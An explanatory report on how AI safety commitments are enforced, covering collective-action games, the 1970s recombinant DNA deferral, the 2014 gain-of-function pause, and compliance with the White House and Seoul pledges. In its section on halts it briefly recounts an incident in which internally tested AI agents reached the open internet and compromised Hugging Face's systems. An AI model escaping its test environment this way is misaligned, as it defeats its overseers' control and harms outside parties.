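# Enforcing AI Safety Commitments: Agreements, Penalties, Development Halts and Law

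## What makes a safety commitment binding

An AI safety commitment is an AI developer's promise to do something, or refrain from something, because its models could cause serious harm. Companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, report accidents and, in a few cases, stop work if their protections fall short. Most of these promises began as statements that a company could drop at will. Since 2023, governments have gathered some of them into joint pledges and turned others into law. The difficulty with all these arrangements is what happens when a developer breaks its promise.

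### Basic terms

The promises mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually measure the computing power used in training. California's law, reproduced in an archive of AI legislation as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A company that trains such models is a frontier developer. Any fixed threshold will become outdated as computers improve, and the law requires a state department to reconsider the definition every year from 2027.

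A safety framework is a document that sets out which dangers a developer tests for, what safeguards it will apply and how it decides whether to proceed. A key part of these frameworks is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments", in which the developer commits to a specified response if a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold. For example, a developer might write that once a model can give expert help with a biological weapon, nobody outside the company gets access until filters block such requests.

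A voluntary commitment is a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats it as a continuation of self-regulation. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

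In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Wildeford lists three pressures on companies to keep voluntary commitments: reputation, the implied threat of regulation, and negligence law. Courts deciding whether a company took reasonable care often look at what similar companies do, so a practice that began as a promise can become a standard in a lawsuit. But Wildeford also observes that companies face few immediate repercussions for dropping a promise. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and removed the promise in early 2025.

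An omission is a failure to do or disclose something promised or required, such as skipping a test or failing to report an accident. Codification means writing a principle or voluntary practice into binding law, as the California law did. The legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. The law requires every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework.

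A halt stops some or all work on a model, and it matters which work. A training halt stops the developer from building the model further. A release halt lets development continue but keeps the model from customers. A limit on internal use restricts what the developer's own staff and systems may do with a model that nobody outside the company can access. A withdrawal takes a model away from people who already have it.

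These stops address different dangers. Gan distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger of using an existing one. A training halt ends only the first danger. A release halt would not have prevented an incident that the legal scholar Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). In July 2026, during an internal test, some 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) found a way onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's law defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so a rule that used this definition would not apply to such a test. The law addresses internal use in separate clauses.

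### Four ways to hold developers to safety principles

Developers can agree on safety commitments among themselves, without a statute. Such an agreement relies on each party's belief that the others are complying, and on the threat that they will stop if one of them cheats. The parties can make it enforceable by signing a contract. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) places such a contract, which would give an outsider the power to order a halt, midway between a company publishing its own rules and a legislature imposing them.

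A regulator or court can instead penalise a developer for omissions. This works only if someone discovers the omission and the penalty exceeds what the developer saved by it. Work on the model continues in the meantime.

Halting development after non-compliance delays the developer, which in a race may hurt it more than a fine. A halt depends on somebody having both the authority and the technical means to stop the work. It can be hard to know in advance whether a given person has both, and Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact".

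Law relies on legislatures, regulators and courts, and it binds developers that never promised anything. It overlaps with the other mechanisms, since compulsory fines and halts usually need a statute. Wildeford describes how voluntary practice commonly becomes law. A company adopts an internal policy, governments and industry turn it into a joint pledge, the pledge becomes ordinary practice, and lawmakers codify it if too few companies comply. Aviation safety followed this route over decades, but Wildeford doubts there will be that much time for AI.

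### Five questions about any commitment

Whether a promise binds anyone depends on the answers to five questions:

1. What exactly did the developer have to do?
2. Who is in a position to detect a breach?
3. Who has the authority to declare that a breach occurred?
4. What follows from that declaration?
5. What ends the sanction?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies a shorter test of accountability, taken from political theory, to AI. Outsiders must be able to observe what a company does, and a competent body must be able to make the company justify its conduct and impose consequences. Rost judges that frontier developers' voluntary commitments fail all three parts of the test, though these ratings are one analyst's. The five questions cover these three conditions and add two more topics, what the company promised and how consequences are lifted.

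If a developer promised only that "we will test before release", it could launch a model that turns out to greatly help hackers and still have kept its promise. The promise doesn't specify any tests, so an hour of trial questions on the morning of the launch would satisfy it. It also doesn't define release, so the developer could give the model to fifty business customers and call that a preview.

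Better wording would fix this, but the tests take place inside the company, and outsiders see only the launch. Unless an inspector, an independent tester or a protected whistleblower has access to the records, outsiders can't tell a skipped test from a passed one.

Suppose an employee does come forward to say that nobody tested the model, and the company replies that an earlier version passed. Someone has to decide whether the earlier version counts. Perez treats the question of whose knowledge counts as a separate problem in designing any stop, and considers it the central issue in the dispute when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. If no one has the power to rule, the employee and the company can keep contradicting each other in the press indefinitely. A regulator that can rule but can't fine the developer or block the model can only embarrass the company.

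If a regulator can pull a model but no rule sets the conditions for its return, the developer does not know what to fix. The regulator might restore access after a week of complaints or keep the model off the market for years, without requiring any change to the model. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None of them fully specifies when operation may resume.

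A version of the promise that answered all five questions might require a government laboratory to run a published set of tests on the final model at least thirty days before any customer gets access, and to send the results to a regulator. The regulator would rule on whether the developer complied. A developer that did not submit its model could not release it until the laboratory had run the tests and the model had passed. These terms are much stricter than the original promise, but some of them now have support inside the industry. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls on governments to make their own testing of the most advanced models mandatory before release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored companies on their 2023 pledges, concludes that future commitments need clear definitions and public verification.

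### Why each developer has a reason to continue

A developer that intends to keep its promise may still break it if it expects its rivals to press on. This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if everyone held back but each gains by going ahead alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow its own pace but not that of the others. Anthropic used a form of this argument when it withdrew its promise to pause.

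Suppose two developers, A and B, have both promised to pause work on a risky model, and each now decides whether to pause. The numbers in the table represent each developer's overall outcome, including profit, market position and its own exposure to an accident. A's result comes first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. So A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which uses a similar table for rivals developing AI, stresses that the pattern depends only on the order of the numbers, so it would be the same if the 4 were 40.

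The sizes of the payoffs do matter, however, for working out a penalty. In this table, continuing brings a developer exactly 1 more than pausing, whatever the other developer does, so an expected penalty above 1 makes pausing the better choice. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, continuing against a rival that pauses yields 2.5, less than the 3 from pausing. Continuing against a rival that continues yields minus 0.5, less than the 0 from pausing. If the 4 in the table were 40, the penalty would have to exceed 37.

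This calculation uses the penalty the developer expects, which may be far below the one set by statute. If the authorities detect a breach and impose a penalty of size F with probability p, the penalty counts only as p × F, at least for a developer that weighs penalties by their likelihood. The condition for the table above is therefore p × F > 1. If the authorities detect and penalize one breach in four, F has to exceed 4, and if they do so for one in twenty, F has to exceed 20. Doubling the chance of detection helps as much as doubling the fine, so who can detect a breach matters as much as the size of the penalty.

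The penalty must also apply when developers break the promise together. If a regulator will punish a lone offender but not the whole industry at once, A now does best to pause when B pauses. But when B continues, A still gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Each developer does what it expects the other to do, so a race that has already begun can continue.

A weak first penalty can still deter violations when the parties interact repeatedly. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) analyses a repeated prisoner's dilemma with graduated sanctions, an idea from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. Penalties accumulate with each violation, so a player that looks ahead has reason to cooperate even if the first penalty is small. This is less reassuring where a single breach could do irreversible damage.

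### What the payoff table leaves out

Gan models several frontier developers that compete for one commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each developer considers only its own share of the risk that its speed adds, and each races harder as more developers join. The main scenario follows three developers from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The model assumes that this takes 18 months if they race. Under a rule binding all three, it would take 69 months. If only one developer slows to that pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. Gan offers these numbers as an illustration and does not claim to estimate the real danger.

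The table also treats the danger as known, and whether there is a dilemma at all can depend on how large the danger is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who always act safely can expect 59 points each over the whole race. Two who always act unsafely can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance that the accumulated risk does not wipe out their winnings. Unsafe play leaves both worse off only if that risk is above about 13 percent. Below that level, both players do better by racing, though it may still harm others.

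Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a related result for two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the shared risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is high, the firms restrain themselves without any government penalty, because each would lose too much in a disaster. In between, either outcome can be stable. Developers that disagree about the risk may thus disagree about which of these cases they are in. *Against racing to AGI* disputes the 4 in the table, arguing that racing increases the racer's own risks and makes opponents more likely to race too.

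Some rivals are also beyond the law's reach. If B operates in another country, the expected penalty of 1.5 applies only to A. The penalty changes A's behaviour as intended, because A now does better by pausing, but B continues as before. A therefore gets 0, the worst result in the original table, while B gets 4. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) explains why a wider authority is hard to build: no global body can enforce an agreement, developers can copy and modify models, and training can take place in secret.

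Secrecy also weakens restraint between firms under the same law. Fudenberg and Koh find that a pause is harder to sustain if a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Inspection can only partly solve this. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and look for traces of fissile material, as Rost notes, but testing an AI model can show that it has a dangerous ability and cannot prove that it lacks one.

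## Two halts in biological research

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain genetic experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did. The halt lasted seven months, and graded safety rules replaced it. Forty years later the US government stopped paying for some research on dangerous viruses. That pause lasted three years, and people on both sides of the dispute criticised it. Supporters of slowing AI development have cited both cases.

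### The request of 1974

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting genetic material from two sources and joining the pieces. They then put this DNA into a host, often the bacterium *E. coli*, which copies the DNA as it multiplies. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts how another biologist, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg to demand that the work stop. Janet Mertz, the graduate student planning the experiment, gave it up.

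By 1973 other researchers had the technique working, and the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee under Berg. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in the journal *Science*, committee members Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The committee asked researchers only to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA.

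The signatories admitted that they had little data and were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the deferral to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The letter set no end date, but scientists who stopped work in July could expect a decision within months.

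### From deferral to graded rules

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) reports 150 participants, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 press representatives and 4 lawyers. The participants agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk.

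Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench. The highest required airlocks, showers on leaving and treatment of the exhaust air. For riskier work, researchers also had to use bacteria and carrier DNA that could barely multiply outside the laboratory. The main changes from the letter were these:

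| Experiment | Letter, July 1974 | Asilomar statement, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Put animal virus genes into bacteria | Defer | Proceed at moderate containment, with weakened hosts |
| Extend antibiotic resistance in bacteria that infect people | Defer if the resistance is new to them | Proceed at moderate or high containment |
| Put DNA from mammals or birds into bacteria | Weigh carefully | Proceed at moderate containment, with weakened hosts |
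| Clone toxin genes | Defer if the host lacks them | Defer |
| Clone DNA from highly dangerous microbes | No separate rule | Defer |
| Grow over 10 litres of a culture that can make harmful products | No separate rule | Defer |

The Asilomar conference lifted most of the halt but also added to the list of deferred experiments. NIH's new advisory committee met immediately afterwards, and NIH accepted the committee's proposal to use the conference's terms until NIH had its own.

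NIH (1976) announced its guidelines on June 23, sixteen months after the Asilomar conference. They were stricter than the Asilomar terms and barred some experiments. They bound NIH's own laboratories and everyone who worked on its grants and contracts. Fredrickson, then the NIH director, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the voluntary agreements were by then "losing their hold on the scientists". He therefore issued the guidelines before completing the environmental review that federal law called for.

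Loosening the NIH guidelines was harder. Fredrickson writes that they needed revision within six months, but NIH had included no procedure for changing them, and they stayed practically frozen for two and a half years. Later revisions came quickly. By 1981, according to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), NIH had exempted work with the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 percent of studies. That year David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-sponsored a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary and drop all penalties. The advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

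### Why scientists complied

*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for a US bioethics commission, reports no known violations during the voluntary phase. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* makes the stronger claim that the moratorium was "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. Cook-Deegan's wording is safer because the letter did not provide for inspections.

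Several things made compliance easy. The technique was new, and the letter mentioned only "several groups" planning to use it more widely. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had pioneered the technique, so some of the people most able to break the halt had themselves called for it. The list was short enough that a laboratory could continue most of its other work. The subject was also narrow. Yi notes that critics have faulted the Asilomar organisers for reducing the debate to technical risk and leaving out wider ethical and social questions. Settling those questions too would probably have taken longer than seven months.

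Fear also encouraged compliance, because scientists who continued the research would have exposed their own laboratories to the hazard first. Their private gain from continuing was therefore smaller than in a pure prisoner's dilemma. Cook-Deegan attributes compliance at first to real concern about the hazard, and later to an understanding that a breach could damage public trust in the field.

Money had a smaller role than it might seem. NIH paid for most of the research, so scientists had a reason to stay on good terms with it, but the 1974 letter did not threaten anyone's grant. Loss of funding became a penalty after NIH made compliance a condition of its support. Cook-Deegan also doubts that restraint would have lasted under heavier or less flexible rules, because the hazards came to look more speculative as the rewards grew.

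### Breaches of the guidelines

The first known breach came in early 1977 at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where researchers were racing Harvard and others to clone the insulin gene. The guidelines allowed only carrier molecules that the NIH director had certified. In January the advisory committee provisionally approved a new carrier, and a postdoctoral researcher, Axel Ullrich, took this as permission to use it. According to Cook-Deegan, Ullrich knew by February 4 that the carrier was not certified, but by early March he had cloned the gene with it. He then destroyed the bacteria and repeated the experiment with a certified carrier. His laboratory's directors announced the success in May without mentioning the breach, which *Science* revealed in September. NIH investigated but took no further action, and the uncertified carrier was eventually found to be safer than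 the permitted ones.

NIH suspended a Harvard professor's recombinant DNA funds because it had no safety agreement from him on file. The Harvard Crimson's *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds* (1977) reported that the agency noticed the gap only after the Environmental Defense Fund asked it to investigate. The suspension lasted five months, and the investigators then cleared him of unsafe practice. In both cases outsiders exposed the problem. NIH's office for this research described itself as "desperately understaffed".

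The one deliberate violation that Cook-Deegan records had heavier consequences. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), put recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without approval from his university's review committees. NIH withheld $162,283 from one of his grants and put conditions on the others. Cline also resigned as head of his department. The Departmental Appeals Board upheld the cut in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982). It did not accept that a later assurance that nobody had been in danger made up for the missing review. Cline had also broken the rules that protect human subjects, which Cook-Deegan considers the more serious offence, so the case doesn't show what penalty a breach of the DNA guidelines alone would have brought.

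### Companies and the city of Cambridge

None of these penalties could apply to a company that took no federal money. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, a government paper on patents, states that the guidelines had "no legal effect" on private research. Johnson reports that most companies chose to follow them anyway. They had some reason to fear stricter rules. Fredrickson counts twelve bills to regulate the research in the Congress of 1977 and 1978, some with heavy penalties. A committee of federal agencies had concluded that only a new law could bind all laboratories. Scientists lobbied against the bills, and none reached a floor vote. The government turned instead to regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration, which could apply the guidelines to private work under powers they already had.

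In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, imposed a moratorium on experiments that needed the higher containment levels while a board of residents studied the matter. In February 1977 it replaced the moratorium with an ordinance that required every laboratory in the city, including private ones, to follow the NIH guidelines and some additional safeguards. Other local governments and several states also regulated the research. Fredrickson saw this patchwork of rules as one of the most serious threats of the period.

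### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The gain-of-function research at issue here alters viruses in ways that may make them more dangerous, often to learn which natural mutations to watch for. On October 17, 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House announced a pause in funding. The government would not fund new projects that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It asked scientists already doing such work with existing grants or private money to pause voluntarily.

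Researchers could still study and test naturally occurring viruses, unless they expected the tests to make the viruses more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, said in 2017 that the pause had at first stopped 21 projects and that NIH had later let 10 of them proceed.

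The restart depended on a policy review. NIH commissioned a study of risks and benefits, and in May 2016 a federal biosecurity board recommended extra oversight for a small part of the research. NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, when its parent department adopted a system of expert review, although the government did not declare the paused experiments safe. A panel would examine proposals likely to create more dangerous versions of potential pandemic viruses before the department funded them.

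Scientists had been divided from the start. Some virologists complained that the pause covered useful work, such as adapting the MERS virus to mice to test treatments. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought the experiments had done almost nothing to prepare for pandemics and could accidentally cause one. In 2019 he and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby objected that the new panel had approved influenza projects without publishing its reasoning. Asilomar's participants also argued about risk, but they agreed on a list of experiments and conditions before most of the work began. The 2014 pause interrupted established research programmes, whose leaders had more to lose than the scientists at Asilomar.

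### The comparison with AI

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in the 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that a technology's value does not make its development unstoppable. Her examples of restraint include the recombinant DNA moratorium. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month AI pause cited gain-of-function research as a similar precedent.

Berg identified a weakness in such comparisons when he wrote about genetics in *Nature* in 2008. He observed that most recombinant DNA researchers of the 1970s worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors worked for companies with commercial interests. The difference is larger for AI. Companies build most frontier models with money from investors and customers, so no agency can stop them by withholding a research grant.

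Yi's history complicates the contrast. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the deferral, and Boyer's efforts to commercialise it led to the founding of Genentech in 1976. So the halt held despite some commercial ambition, but there was no product to sell yet, and the UCSF breach came once the race for insulin was under way. This fits Berg's view better than Grace's, because the deferral held at a stage that frontier AI has already passed.

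The other dispute is about international reach. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key actor in the guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic, which suggests that a professional community can coordinate across borders. Such a community could do little about a government that worked in secret. In 1982 NIH's committee declined to add a ban on biological weapons to the guidelines because, as Johnson reports, a 1972 treaty already covered them. The Soviet Union had joined that treaty but was running a secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

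## The White House and Seoul commitments

The US government had no research grants to withhold from AI companies, so it began by asking them for promises. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments, and in May 2024 Britain and South Korea obtained a second set from companies in North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. The second set included a promise not to build a model at all if the company could not keep its risks within limits.

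### The White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended to follow the commitments until laws on the same subjects took effect. None of the eight commitments required a company to stop work. The three-page text set no penalty and assigned no one to monitor compliance.

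Its July version also applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. A company could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4, skip the tests and still keep its commitment. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. This brought in developers behind the frontier but still excluded any new model weaker than its developer's best.

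*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, was the first comprehensive check on whether the companies did what they had promised. Wang's team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, which made 480 company-indicator pairs across 16 companies. Two researchers independently scored every pair, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

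| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Attack one's own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 23% (17% in the abstract) |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Publish models' abilities, limits and proper uses | 64% |
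| Study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Help with major problems such as climate change and cancer | 35% |

Companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already doing much of what the commitments asked. If so, a high score may reflect what a company was doing anyway.

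The 92 percent score for marking AI-generated content is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that made such models averaged 84 percent.

The study's abstract reports an average score of 17 percent for model weight security, with 11 companies scoring zero. The detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which leaves ten zeros and raises the average to 23 percent. The overall average of 53 percent matches the table. On either count, most of the companies had published nothing to show that they guarded their weights.

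A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove a breach. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its weights very well but not disclose how, since the details could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

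A point does not prove much either. The commitments set no standard for how much was enough, so Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

Some companies published their own accounts of how they had kept the promises. The researchers disagreed with parts of these accounts, including one claim each by Meta and Salesforce, and nobody had the authority to settle either dispute. Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, but the researchers looked for sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for finding software flaws, but had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

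### The Seoul commitments

At the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When the magazine asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough given this, the ministry replied that the agreements just reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

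Those agreements were the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted on May 21, 2024. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments. The other seven, listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, were xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, China's Zhipu, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

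Each company agreed to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how it would keep its models below them. It would publish these in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds. On paper, this requires them to halt both training and release in that case. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed this as a promise to halt extremely risky models until companies could make them safe, and added that regulation would have to accompany the commitments.

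The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and decide whether a model has crossed one. A company may continue if it assesses that the risk remaining after safeguards is below its own threshold. Under the text it should be possible to tell whether a breach has occurred, but no outside body is assigned to check. Companies need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk. They may withhold commercially sensitive information if disclosing it would do more harm than good. A company whose model crossed a threshold could raise the threshold if it publicly gave its reasons.

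At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Companies still set their own thresholds in the frameworks they later published.

### Who published a framework

Four more companies signed on February 7, 2025, three days before the Paris summit. According to MLex (2025), they were Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The table combines the lists in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), both by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

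| | Signed in May 2024 | Signed in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published none | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | MiniMax, 01.AI |

The deadline had some effect. Wildeford, writing from Paris that week, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and xAI. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories just after the deadline. It found that six had fully met the commitments, four had met them in part and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency.

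xAI was late with a finished document. It had only a draft ready for Paris and did not replace it until August 2025. Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026, 17 months after the deadline.

The Seoul text has no penalty for this, and the clearest consequence for the two companies was a bad grade in the index, which gave Mistral an F and Z.ai a D-minus. DeepSeek, which never signed, also got an F. When grading safety frameworks, reviewers gave a little credit to companies that had no framework but had signed commitments, so a developer that signed and did nothing could score slightly higher than one that made no commitment.

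Mistral replied in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises open models. Mistral publishes its model weights, so the businesses that use them can build in whatever controls they need. It added that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is also a risk. This is a fair point about who controls a model after release, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hadn't published the framework it promised for its own decisions before release. Those decisions matter more for an open model, because the developer cannot recall weights that other people have copied. Meta, which had also released open models, did publish a framework.

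### What the frameworks promise

A company could meet the Seoul deadline with a document that committed it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. These criteria go well beyond the Seoul text, so a low score does not mean that a company broke its promise. The study assessed what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

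Some of the findings are directly relevant to the Seoul promise to stop. Under most frameworks, the company "may consider" a pause or will pause "as appropriate", and executives usually make the final decision. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least half marks for describing how they decide whether to proceed, but all of them scored below 25 percent for defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could check. Seven made no commitment to internal audits, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

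Two companies rewrote their frameworks during the research. In its February draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the August version, it dropped the outside tests and wrote that it "may" notify the authorities. Google DeepMind replaced the three internal councils it had named as overseeing its framework with an unnamed "appropriate governance function". It also allowed itself to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models.

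Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for changes of this kind. They acknowledge that a company may have learned that its original wording was impractical, or may have changed the document without changing its practice. But the Seoul signatories had agreed to explain publicly why their approaches changed, so weakening a commitment without explanation is better evidence of a broken promise than a low score is. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic published long explanations when it withdrew its promise to pause.

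OpenAI's testing shows how hard it can be to identify a breach. The company told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing a model only after it had been widely used inside OpenAI for a time. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment, but the text does not require outside testing or specify whether internal use counts as deployment. OpenAI was the only company in the index to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, which exposed it to a criticism its rivals avoided.

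### Later scorecards

The July 2026 index covers much more than the Seoul commitments. Seven reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators that range from safety tests to military work. Anthropic again had the highest grade, a C-plus, and xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek failed. Since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published seven months earlier, Anthropic's score had gone from 2.67 to 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI's score had fallen from 1.17 to 0.65, and Meta's had risen from 1.10 to 1.32.

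According to the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made their safeguards depend on what competitors did, so frameworks that were supposed to restrain a prisoner's dilemma now allow these companies to lower their standards if a competitor does.

There is reason to treat the grades with some caution. The institute organised the 2023 open letter for an AI pause, and Axios points out that several of the institute's reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. The finding about pause promises is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new frameworks.

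### Vague wording and the path to law

The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the short Seoul text. It lets companies decide when to assess risks during training, whether to consider outside evaluations and how far to involve governments. This wording made it easier for companies with different products, under governments as different as those of the United States, China and the Emirates, to sign the same text. A more exact text would probably have had fewer signatories. Meta signed at Seoul but declined to sign the European Union's more detailed code of practice, and xAI accepted only the code's chapter on safety and security. The comparison is imperfect, since the code also helps companies show that they comply with a binding law.

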